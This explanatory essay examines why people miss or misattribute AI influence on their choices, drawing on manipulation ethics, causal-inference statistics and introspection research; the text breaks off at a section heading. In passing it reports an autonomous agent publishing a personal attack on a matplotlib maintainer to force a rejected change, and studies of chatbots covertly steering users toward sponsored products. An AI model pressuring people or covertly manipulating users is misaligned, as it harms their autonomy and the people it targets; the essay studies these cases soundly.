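# Why people fail to recognise AI influence on their decisions

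## What AI influence is and what it means to miss it

People use AI systems to draft emails, compare products, plan trips and analyse data, and the answers change some of what they do next. Often they do not notice the change, or they attribute it to something else. For example, an office manager planning her staff's summer outing asks an AI assistant for ideas. The assistant lists five, with a boat trip at the top. She likes the idea and books a boat. Two weeks later a colleague asks how she thought of it, and she answers sincerely that everybody seemed to need a day on the water.

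She may be right about that. But suppose she would have booked the museum if the assistant had put it first. Then AI influenced her decision. AI influence means that a different output from an AI system would have changed a decision, belief or text, or how likely it was. Her answer to the colleague was then a misattribution, which means crediting an AI-influenced result to another cause, such as one's own judgement, another person's choice or a natural trend.

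Poor memory alone can produce an answer like hers. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 participants thought up solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say where each idea and each sentence had come from. When the chatbot had helped with the idea and the participant had written the sentence alone, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than when the participant had done both alone. For someone who would otherwise be right 95% of the time, that would mean being right about half the time. Participants also overrated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas. The experiment tested whether people remember who thought of something, not whether it changed what they did. But once the manager has forgotten the list, she can hardly credit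 the assistant with her outing.

### What counts as influence

The definition rests on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the system's output had been different. The manager might have booked a boat without any AI, but chosen the museum if the assistant had listed it first. In that case the order of the list determined her choice, even though the outing is the same one she would have booked alone. If instead she read all five suggestions carefully and would have picked the boat whatever they were, then she used an AI system but it did not influence her choice. Influence can also be a matter of degree. If putting the boat first raises the chance that she books it from 30% to 60%, that is influence, even though she might have booked it either way.

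Good advice is also influence, so a decision can be influenced without anything having gone wrong. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of a passenger who yells to warn the driver of an accident. The yell is meant to change what the driver does, and nobody would object to it. Counting errors is therefore a poor way to look for influence. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026) that research on reliance usually assumes a decision has a right answer, so that researchers can see when a person has accepted a wrong recommendation or overridden a correct one. When two options are both defensible, such as a boat trip and a museum visit, there is no such mistake to find.

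Persuasion is only one kind of influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines persuading people as offering them reasons they can evaluate. An AI assistant may do this by pointing out that a boat fits the buyer's budget. It can also influence the choice by listing that boat first, even though a place at the top of a list is not a reason to buy it.

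Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, looked for one kind of harm in about 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. It searched for exchanges with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality in roughly 1 conversation in 1,300, value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. The rates of severe cases are low, but none of these figures measures how often AI influences people, because they leave out conversations in which sound advice changes somebody's mind.

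### How people miss it

The manager's staff don't know that an AI system was involved. The invitation came from a colleague, so they assume the boat trip was her idea. This mistake is easy to make because AI involvement often leaves no outward signs. The research that Zindulka and colleagues review found that people do little better than chance at identifying AI-generated text. Sometimes the concealment is deliberate. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) studies the persuasive tactics of covert AI agents in a field experiment that ended early, and its coding scheme covers claims to authority, from professional credentials to first-person experience.

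The manager, by contrast, knows that she consulted an assistant but does not see that it made a difference. *First Impressions* (2026) measured something close to this with AI summaries that people read alongside information from other users. The summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them so, and they often swayed people who had marked them as unhelpful. Telling such people to be more sceptical of AI would not solve the problem, because they are already sceptical but underestimate how far it has moved them. Something similar seems to happen when chatbots behave in ways that a critic would call manipulative. According to the literature review in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), users perceive some of this behaviour as ordinary assistance.

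Suppose the same assistant has given the same list to several hundred office managers. The boat-hire company sees that office bookings are well up on last year and concludes that boat trips have come into fashion. Unlike the manager, the company has noticed a change, but it attributes the change to other people's tastes or to a natural trend. Asking a customer would not help much, because each one would sincerely say they had wanted a boat trip.

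These cases call for different remedies. A line at the foot of the invitation disclosing the use of AI would inform the staff, but it would not help the manager, who already knew, or the hire company, which would never see it.

### Where a lean comes from

A lean is the option that an AI system favours, whether because of its instructions, its training or a goal of its own. The manager can't tell which of these put the boat first.

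The simplest explanation is that the assistant's operator, the business that runs it, may have told it to recommend certain boat-hire firms, perhaps because they pay the operator. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a similar arrangement, in which a chat agent promoted sponsored books to shoppers.

A system may also favour boat trips over museums without anyone having told it to. The texts it learned from may have praised boat trips more, or the people who rated its answers during training may have liked cheerful suggestions, and the preference emerged as a by-product. Herdagdelen and colleagues speak of "AI priors" and worry that these will settle consequential decisions in science and policy if experts defer to them. In such cases nobody intended the influence, and no contract or prompt would reveal it.

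Or the system might pursue a goal of its own, for example by favouring outings so complicated that the manager has to come back with more questions. Clear real-world examples are hard to find. Anthropic (2026) describes the nearest one. A maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected a code change from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal. It is difficult to tell from the outside whether the agent had a goal of its own or was pursuing somebody's task far too zealously. Nobody could have missed the pressure, because it was public.

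Most experiments on AI influence test leans that come from an instruction, because a researcher can randomly choose which option to tell the system to favour but can't feasibly retrain a model for every participant. Herdagdelen and colleagues did this with professional data analysts, who did not know that their agent had a randomly assigned lean. These experiments show how far people follow a lean, but they cannot show how many assistants in ordinary use have one or how strong it is.

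*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared an explicitly steered model, a model without explicit steering, and a set of flip cards. On health topics, the steered model was more likely than the other model or the flip cards to flip a participant's belief. The model without explicit steering was less likely than the flip cards to strengthen a belief. These results suggest that a system can shift beliefs without explicit steering, though not necessarily in the same direction as a steered one.

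### Choice architecture, defaults and nudges

A lean can reach a person through argument, but also through choice architecture, which is how options are presented, including their order, labels and number, and whether one is already selected. A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. If the assistant drafts a booking form with the boat filled in, the boat is the default, and a manager who signs without reading will go by boat. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that shifts behaviour without removing options or altering incentives. Moving the museum to the top of the list would be a nudge, but offering a discount on museum tickets would not, because it changes the incentives.

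The idea of the nudge comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who recommended measures such as defaults that encourage people to save for retirement and cafeterias that put healthier food where customers will take it. According to Susser and colleagues, Thaler and Sunstein argue that people are so sensitive to the setting of a choice that whoever designs the setting cannot avoid influencing them, and might as well do it for their good. The point that influence is unavoidable applies directly to an AI assistant. If it lists five outings, one of them has to come first, and no order is neutral. Even a random order would favour one outing each time, though not always the same one.

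### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Susser and colleagues argue that some nudges are manipulation. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if its targets are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because it works openly and helps people to think. Placing the salad at eye level is "plausibly manipulative", although it may be justified. This account clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, because people usually know when somebody is arguing with them or threatening them. It also fits the experience of feeling played after discovering the influence.

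Klenk (2022), in *(Online) manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. In one counterexample, which Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father does not want his daughter to visit New York. He conceals nothing and tells her over and over that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, a woman who works in online marketing starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly what the advertisers are doing and why, and she tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

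Klenk also has an argument that does not depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must be hidden, an attempt that the target sees through is not manipulation. Whether a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride is a manipulator would then depend on how alert the buyer is, when it should depend on the salesman. Worse, this view suggests that victims who could have noticed are partly at fault, and it encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators.

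This argument is less damaging than it looks. Susser and colleagues do say that a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware, but they also write that "it is the attempted covertness that is central to manipulation". On that reading, the salesman is still to blame because he tried to manipulate, even though he failed. Klenk considers this reply and says that Susser and colleagues reject it, which seems a harsh reading of their text. The cases are harder to answer. Susser and colleagues suspect that most open guilt-tripping is a bungled attempt at covert manipulation. But a bungled attempt ought not to work, and the advertisements worked on the marketer after she had seen through them. The same thing happens in experiments. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants recognised, without being told, that an AI adviser was building their personal circumstances into its argument, and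 their rankings of the options still shifted.

On Klenk's own account, manipulation is careless influence. Manipulators want somebody to do, think or feel something, and they choose their method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because the first word wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy. The definition is broad enough to include a great deal of ordinary selling and much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this and treats "manipulation" as a description that leaves open whether the act was wrong.

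The two accounts disagree about the boat. If the operator sells the top place in the list and clearly marks it as sponsored, the influence is in the open, so Susser and colleagues would probably not call it manipulation. Klenk still would, if the operator uses the top place because it sells and does not care whether it shows the manager any reasons she may have for choosing a boat. If the boat came first only as a by-product of training, Susser and colleagues would find no manipulator, because their definition requires an intention, but the manager could miss the influence as easily as if someone had intended it.

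Klenk notes in the later article on generative AI that "hidden" is vague. It could refer to the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or how the message came about. On the last reading, any influence from undeclared AI-generated content would count as manipulation, including the invitation to the staff. Some recent work on AI avoids the issue. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, describes manipulation as something that "often operates covertly", which is compatible with either view.

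### Influence that a person would endorse

Suppose somebody tells the manager everything, including the order of the list and the sponsorship, and she doesn't mind. The outing went well, and she would happily use the assistant again. Was there ever a problem?

Susser and colleagues think manipulation harms the process of deciding, whatever the outcome, so even a manipulator who steers people towards goals they have chosen for themselves does them some harm. They imagine a person whose lifelong bad habit disappears one day. The person would be glad to be rid of it, but might also be deeply confused and suspicious about what caused the change. They accept that a benefit can outweigh the harm, as when manipulating someone is the only way to save that person's life, but they expect such cases to be rare.

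Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that this builds the loss of autonomy into the definition. They argue that a manipulator's target can remain fully autonomous, and that whether a technology deprives people of autonomy should be tested empirically. The account they criticise lends this some support, because Susser and colleagues require only that people could in principle reflect on their motives and endorse them, not that they examine every motive. A manager who hears the whole story and doesn't mind appears to meet that standard.

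She may be delighted with the boat and still annoyed that somebody paid for its place on the list, so it matters whether she is endorsing the boat or the paid placement. She can judge the influence only because somebody told her about it. Most people who miss an influence are never told, so the claim that they would endorse it is a guess, often made by the biased party. That guess is safe enough for a passenger's warning shout but not for a paid recommendation.

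Her approval also would not make her original account of the outing true. It would not help the hire company either, if the company has already ordered a second boat because it believes boat outings have become popular with offices.

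## Why one decision cannot show whether an AI changed it

Whether the manager's account of her outing is true depends on what she would have booked if the assistant had put the museum first. Nobody knows, because that never happened. A better memory would not help her, and a complete record of the conversation would show that the assistant put the boat first, but not what she would have booked otherwise.

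Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). Each person has two potential outcomes, one under a treatment and one under an alternative. The effect of the treatment on that person is the difference between the two outcomes. But a person gets either the treatment or the alternative, so only one outcome happens and nobody can observe the difference. In the manager's case, the treatment is the list with the boat on top, and the alternative is the same list with the museum on top.

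People often draw conclusions about single causes in everyday life, and they are usually right. In Holland's example, someone flicks a light switch, the light comes on, and it seems obvious that the flick caused it. That inference is sound only if the room would otherwise have stayed dark. If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, one flick would prove very little. The inference also assumes that earlier flicks have not changed how the light responds to the next one.

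Decisions rarely meet that second condition. The manager could open a new session, have the assistant list the museum first, and ask herself what she would book now. But she has already seen the boat, booked it and explained to a colleague why it was a good idea, so she can't return to the state of mind she was in before she chose. If she repeated the request fifty times, she might learn that the assistant nearly always puts boats first, but she still would not know whether that tendency changed her booking.

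Holland's alternative is to study a group instead of an individual. Researchers randomly assign people to the treatment or a comparison condition. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the treatment's average effect. Nearly all the experimental evidence on AI influence comes from comparisons of this kind.

### From group averages to individual choices

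*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports two such averages. When a chatbot tried to persuade shoppers to choose sponsored books, 61.2% of them chose one, compared with 26.8% when it only placed the sponsored books first. So persuasion raised the rate by 34.4 percentage points.

A shopper who has just picked a sponsored book would want to know something slightly different, which is how likely it is that they would have picked an unsponsored one without the persuasion. This is the probability of causation, the chance that a given outcome would not have occurred without the influence. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call it the probability of necessity. They show that a randomised experiment sets a minimum for it:

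(p1 − p0) / p1

Here p1 is the rate of the outcome with the influence and p0 is the rate without it. For the sponsored books, the minimum is (0.612 − 0.268) / 0.612, or 56%.

If 1,000 shoppers talked to the persuasive chatbot, 612 would choose a sponsored book. If the same 1,000 used the other chatbot instead, about 268 would. Even if all of those 268 are among the 612, the other 344, or 56% of the 612, would choose a sponsored book only because of the persuasion.

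The true share could be higher than 56%, because a sales pitch puts some people off. Suppose 100 of the 268 would pick an unsponsored book if the chatbot praised the sponsored ones. Then only 168 of the 612 would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, and persuasion accounts for the other 444, or 73%. The averages are even compatible with 100%. The share is exactly 56% only if persuasion never puts anybody off, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. Because of sampling error, the minimum itself could plausibly lie between about 48% and 63%.

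So persuasion caused at least 56% of these choices, but no single shopper can tell whether it caused theirs, because those who were persuaded had much the same experience as those who would have chosen a sponsored book anyway. Both groups asked for a book, liked the sound of one and took it.

Courts face this problem when somebody sues over a harmful exposure. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often asked whether the exposure more than doubled the risk, because the probability of causation is then above 50%. The persuasive chatbot meets that standard, since 61.2% is about 2.3 times 26.8%. But if all 612 shoppers sued and a court found for every one of them, it could be wrong in 268 cases, and nobody could tell from the averages which ones.

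The 56% also depends on what the persuasive chatbot is compared with. Holland stresses that a cause has an effect only relative to some other cause. In the same experiment, 22.4% of shoppers chose a sponsored book when they used an ordinary search engine that moved those books up the results. The minimum for the chatbot rises to 63% if it is compared with that search engine, even though its shoppers' purchases are the same.

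These figures also miss some of the AI's influence because they record only whether the chosen book was sponsored. If a shopper would have chosen one sponsored thriller but the chatbot persuaded them to choose another, they count as unaffected. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends the method to outcomes with more than two values, as a choice among many books requires.

Knowing more about the shoppers can narrow the range. Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, divides people into groups by characteristics such as age, works out the limits within each group and then combines them. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 1,000 shoppers arrive with no book in mind. Persuasion raises their rate of sponsored choices from 50% to 90%. Among the 500 who already have a book in mind, it raises the rate from 3.6% to 32.4%. The overall rates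 are still 26.8% and 61.2%. But in the undecided group persuasion can have changed at most 250 choices, because the other 250 shoppers would have chosen a sponsored book anyway. Over both groups together, the range shrinks from 56–100% to 56–67%. A shopper who had a book in mind can be fairly confident that persuasion made the difference, with a probability of at least 89%, but for an undecided shopper the probability is between 44% and 56%.

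All this applies to people whom researchers randomly assigned to a chatbot. People who choose to use one may be easier or harder to persuade, and Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a painkiller to show how much that can matter. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the formula gives a minimum probability of causation of 12.5%. There are also records of 2,000 patients who decided for themselves. Of the 1,000 who took the drug, 2 died, and of the 1,000 who didn't, 28 died. The trial implies that about 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among those who didn't take it account for all of those, so both of the people who took it and died would otherwise have lived, and the probability of causation is 100%.

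The trial alone was misleading because the terminally ill patients had all avoided the drug. An experiment on shopping assistants could mislead in the same way. If people with firm tastes avoid the assistants, for example, the experiment would understate the effect on the people who use them.

### Evidence from several choices

Someone who can watch many purchases is better placed than the shopper to find out what the chatbot is doing. Suppose a consumer group wants to know whether a bookshop's chatbot steers customers by persuasion or only lists the sponsored books first. Before it sees any purchases, the group puts the probability of steering at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19.

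A sponsored purchase is 61.2 / 26.8 = 2.284 times as likely if the chatbot steers, so by Bayes' rule each one multiplies the odds of steering by 2.284. An unsponsored purchase has a probability of 38.8% with steering and 73.2% without, so each one lowers the odds, multiplying them by 0.530. The group converts the odds back into a probability by dividing the odds by one plus the odds.

| Sponsored purchases | Multiply the starting odds by | New odds | Probability of steering |
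|---|---|---|---|
| None seen yet | – | 0.053 | 5% |
| 1 out of 1 | 2.284 | 0.120 | 11% |
| 6 out of 10 | 2.284⁶ × 0.530⁴ = 11.2 | 0.589 | 37% |
| 12 out of 20 | 2.284¹² × 0.530⁸ = 125 | 6.59 | 87% |

After ten purchases, the group should still think the chatbot is probably not steering, even though six in ten is almost exactly the rate a steering chatbot would produce. Steering was unlikely to begin with, and ten purchases are little evidence.

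Even this slow progress is possible only under three conditions. The group has to know the baseline rate at which people would buy sponsored books without steering. If the sponsored books were popular and 40% of customers would have bought one anyway, twelve in twenty would raise the probability to only 21%, not 87%. The group also has to know which books are sponsored, because otherwise it has nothing to count. Finally, the customers must choose independently. If twelve members of one book club buy the same title, their purchases are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

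The shop knows which books it has promoted and can measure the baseline at any time by switching the persuasion off for some customers. Customers normally don't know which books were promoted or what the baseline is, and each sees only their own purchases.

The 87% is also the probability that the chatbot steers people, not the probability that it changed a particular sale. If the chatbot does steer people, persuasion caused at least 56% of the sponsored purchases. For each of the twelve buyers, the probability that it changed their choice is therefore at least 0.87 × 0.56, or 49%. The group can be fairly sure that the chatbot steers people without knowing whether it steered a particular buyer.

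### How many people an experiment needs

Persuasion in the book experiment had an unusually large effect. Smaller shifts take far more people to detect, and a common rule of thumb gives the number needed in each of two groups:

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the outcome rate averaged over the two groups, and d is the shift to be detected. The rule gives an experiment 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. It assumes a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no shift. The normal curve values for these two choices are 0.84 and 1.96 respectively, and twice the square of their sum is 15.7, which rounds to 16.

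When about half of people would choose an option anyway, detecting a shift of 5 percentage points requires 16 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 1,600 people per group. Detecting a shift of 2 points requires 10,000. Halving the shift quadruples the number of people needed because the shift is squared in the formula.

The book experiment had about 400 people in each condition. That was more than enough to detect the 34-point effect of persuasion, which requires only about 33 people per group under the rule. But it was too few to determine whether a chatbot that lists sponsored books first sells more of them than a search engine does. The rates were 26.8% and 22.4%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reliably detecting a 4.4-point gap at those rates would take roughly 1,500 people per group, so the result is weak evidence that the gap is zero.

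A shift of 2 percentage points makes almost no difference to any one person, but across ten million customers it amounts to 200,000 purchases. A company with that many customers can detect the effect in an afternoon. The office manager plans only one summer outing a year, so she could not detect it in her own decisions even if she paid careful attention to them all her life.

### Seeing AI influence where there is none

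People easily miss AI influence because they lack evidence of it, and the same lack of evidence lets them see influence that isn't there. Telling them to suspect it more could therefore make this second mistake more common.

Chance alone will produce convincing but false cases of AI influence. Suppose 1,000 customers each buy ten books through a chatbot that never persuades anyone, and sponsored books make up 26.8% of purchases. About 28 of the customers will end up with six or more sponsored books. If they check their purchases, they will find a suspicious pattern, and some may post about it, while the other customers will have no such pattern to report.

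People also form folk theories about algorithms, which *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) defines as "intuitive, informal theories" that people develop to explain what technological systems do. Its participants believed, for example, that feed algorithms ignore the emotional weight of posts. Such theories may be right, but *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) points out that most research on them examines what they reveal about users' perceptions, not whether they are correct.

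Popowski and colleagues tested whether people could work out how an algorithm ranks posts. They showed each of 1,250 participants a feed of political posts that one of 25 algorithms had ranked, without saying how it worked. Participants practised guessing which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, with feedback, and then guessed without feedback. They were right 85% of the time when the algorithm followed a single familiar idea, such as putting the most-liked or the most toxic posts first, and applied it much as they would themselves. For all the other algorithms, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Less than 1% of the people given one of these other algorithms came up with a largely correct theory of how it worked.

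Participants did well with some rankings that came from large language models but badly with a simple count of words like "I" and "me", because it didn't occur to them to look for that. Complexity therefore doesn't explain their failures. Commercial feeds typically combine many signals, including some that users can't see, such as how long people linger on a post. The experiment was short, and people might learn more over months of use, but they would have to do so without anyone telling them whether they were right.

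A wrong theory can also seem to work. Posts with many likes tend to have many views and reposts as well, so someone who believes that a feed rewards reposts will often predict it correctly even if it counts only likes. Of all the participants, 8% got at least 80% of their predictions right with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real algorithm, which gave them good reason to feel confident in a wrong explanation.

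In June 2026 Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, launched a World Cup channel, and users began to complain that the community was changing as more men arrived. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (Zhou and Zhou, 2026) analysed 262 comments from eight busy discussions. Some users attributed the change to the recommendation algorithm, some to the company's wish for new customers and some to other people. In the 70 comments that gave both a cause and a response, the two were strongly associated. Users who blamed the algorithm mostly wanted technical ways to keep groups apart, while those who blamed people more often wanted to enforce the community's norms or teach them to newcomers.

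Zhou and Zhou did not try to establish who was right or how much the audience had really changed. A World Cup gets people talking about football on any social network, whatever its algorithm does. A user who blames the algorithm may spend weeks adjusting their feed to reduce football talk that would have ended with the final anyway. Field experiments that change the feed for some users and not others can separate the algorithm's effect from the event's, but a user who sees only one feed has nothing to compare it with.

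People make the same mistake with text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants tried to tell AI-written text from human writing and were right 50–52% of the time. Suppose a reader is right 52% of the time about both kinds of text, and that AI wrote 500 of the 10,000 books in a shop. The reader will correctly label 260 of those books as AI-written and wrongly give 4,560 of the others the same label. A book with that label therefore has a 5.4% chance of being AI-written, compared with 5% for any book in the shop. If AI had written half the books, the reader's AI labels would be right 52% of the time, and random labels would be right 50% of the time. Dibia also cites research in which people who use language models for writing every day did much better, identifying AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy.

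Even when people agree on which writing looks human, their judgement may have little to do with who wrote it. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work, and the researchers warned half of them that an AI detection tool would analyse their writing. Then 251 judges compared pairs of texts and picked the one "written by a human". The judges picked the warned writer's text 54% of the time, but their choices did not depend on how much the writers had relied on AI. The warning seems to have changed the writing in some way that the judges took as a sign of a human writer.

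Dibia's own study covered 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 35.1% of the reviews of books about generative AI (only 13 of 37) and in 5.7% of the reviews of gardening books. Nobody knows how many were right. Books about AI may contain more AI-written text, or the subject may put the idea into readers' heads. Reviewers often used "AI-generated" to mean that a book was shallow or formulaic. In other cases, several reviewers of the same book independently gave concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist or passages that looked like pasted chatbot answers. This evidence is much stronger because, as in the bookshop, the baseline matters. Many books by human authors are shallow, but very few name an author who does not seem to exist.

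Detection software also makes mistakes, particularly when a person writes a text and then has an AI system tidy it up. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) warns that detectors have difficulty with such texts and may lead to false accusations. It mentions an estimate that AI generated 10.86% of the articles on the blogs of 246 large companies, but points out that some of the writers may have used AI only to make their own writing more readable. In that case AI influenced the wording but perhaps none of the ideas, and labelling the whole article as either human or AI-generated would be wrong.

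## Why people misreport what moved them

If asked what moved her, the office manager would answer readily, as most people do when asked why they took a job or bought a car, but she may not have been able to observe how she decided. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and concluded that people have little or no ability to observe their own reasoning. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, also consider repression, but they think a more common obstacle is that people cannot inspect much of their own minds.

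### Reasons that come from a theory

Posing as consumer researchers, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

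Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they made it. Someone explaining why they preferred a pair of stockings would therefore mention its quality and not its position on the right, which doesn't seem like a plausible reason to prefer it.

If that is correct, a stranger should be able to give much the same explanation as the person who made the choice. In another experiment, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moved the students were, but 86% of those whose version included it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the shorter version, and saw the description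 only afterwards, predicted almost exactly the same effect. The first group's reports of the description's effect were therefore no more accurate than the second group's guesses.

According to the theory, people can correctly report what moved them when the real cause is both conspicuous and plausible, as when someone leaves a cinema because of a fire alarm. An AI assistant often supplies a plausible cause and an implausible one together. Suppose it lists the boat trip first and adds that the price fits the budget. Even if the manager chooses the trip mainly because it came first, the manager will still mention the budget.

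An older experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe is closer to her situation, because it involved a hint. The psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. After they had been stuck for several minutes, he casually set one cord swinging as he walked past. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other. When asked where the idea came from, they said things like "It just dawned on me." One of them, a psychology professor, recalled an image of monkeys swinging from trees.

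Even after persistent questioning, just under a third of participants mentioned Maier's hint, and they may have been guessing too. Maier showed some participants a second hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found useless. All of them said that this hint had helped and that the real one had played no part.

### What the critics dispute

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that many claims of unconscious influence rest on weak tests of awareness. In their view, researchers should ask people about whatever drove the choice, immediately, before they forget, and give them the same cues they had when they chose. The test must also avoid distortions that affect the answer but not the choice, such as a wish to look sensible.

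Critics think Nisbett and Wilson asked people about the wrong thing in their stocking experiment. Suppose a shopper works from left to right, compares each pair with the one before, and keeps the later pair unless it seems worse. She will end up with the right-most pair, and her immediate reason will be that it seemed at least as good as the others. Position mattered only because it set the order in which she looked, so when she says it didn't affect her, she is reporting her thoughts correctly. Nisbett and Wilson similarly suspected that people were following the shopper's habit of holding off on the first things they see.

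This is a good objection to the claim that the shopper's reasoning was unconscious, but it does not show that her account of the result is right. If the same pairs had been in the opposite order, she would probably have picked a different one. She can be aware of every comparison she made and still not know that the layout determined which pair she picked. Similarly, the manager might describe exactly how she weighed up the boat without realising that she would have judged the museum just as favourably if it had come first.

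Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. This is another weakness, because experiments chosen that way can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to be harmless did affect people. The psychologists' guesses were therefore no better than their participants', which fits their theory rather well.

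It is also hard to tell which individuals were wrong about what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such questions, the pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students rarely mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. But up to half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, and for them these reasons may well have been the true ones.

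About a third of the students did agree, when asked specifically, that the word pairs had probably affected them. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number the pairs had influenced. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words nobody recognised a real influence, and for others far more students reported one than can have experienced it. Even a ratio of 100% would not have meant that the students who reported an influence were the ones who had been influenced.

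### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observe in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article may be the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no experimental programme continued its work. Johansson's team had already used a card trick to catch people giving false reasons.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

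Participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when counting those they mentioned in an interview afterwards. They had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. Those with unlimited time noticed slightly more switches, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike. The researchers called the effect choice blindness, meaning that people fail to notice they have been given an option they did not choose, and still give reasons for choosing it.

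Three raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and certain as the others. Some explanations cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde, so these can't have been the original reasons. Others fitted only the original choice. One participant, for example, praised a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph now on the table looked solemn. So at least some people were remembering their real reasons.

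Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed but were too polite to say so. The test also does well by Newell and Shanks's standards, since the researchers asked for reasons within moments, while the participant held the photograph.

The experiment did not test influence on the choice itself, since participants chose freely and the experimenter changed the outcome later. The stakes were also low, whereas an office manager who had booked a museum would notice if a boat had been booked instead. The result is still relevant to AI influence in a narrower way, because it shows that people can explain a choice they never made as well as one they did. A confident, detailed and sincere explanation is therefore poor evidence that the stated reasons produced the choice.

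In another experiment, with faces and abstract patterns, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom also found that participants often later remembered the substituted picture as the one they had chosen.

### Bias in other people

People more readily believe all this of others than of themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), people rated themselves as less affected by various known biases than the average American, their classmates or their fellow travellers at an airport. In a further study, participants who had rated themselves better than average read about how the tendency to do so could have affected them, but still insisted that their ratings were accurate.

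Nisbett and Wilson's argument helps explain why people misreport what moved them. Somebody who wants to know whether a bias affected them will look inward for signs of it. If introspection can't detect the bias, they will be reassured whether or not it affected them. They judge other people by their behaviour, because they can't look inside them.

People seem to show the blind spot only for biases they have heard of or find believable. Nisbett and Wilson describe a series of experiments in which Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help somebody in distress when others are present. However the researchers put the question, the participants denied that the others had affected them. Latané and Darley then described the experiments to people who had not taken part. These people predicted that the presence of others would not affect anyone, including themselves.

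Many people already believe that AI can sway its users, but they are likely to have a blind spot about its influence on themselves. The manager could accept every warning she reads about chatbots and assume it applies to her staff. The influence of the order of items in a list is more like that of the silent bystanders, because it may not occur to her that the order could sway anyone.

### Whose idea it was

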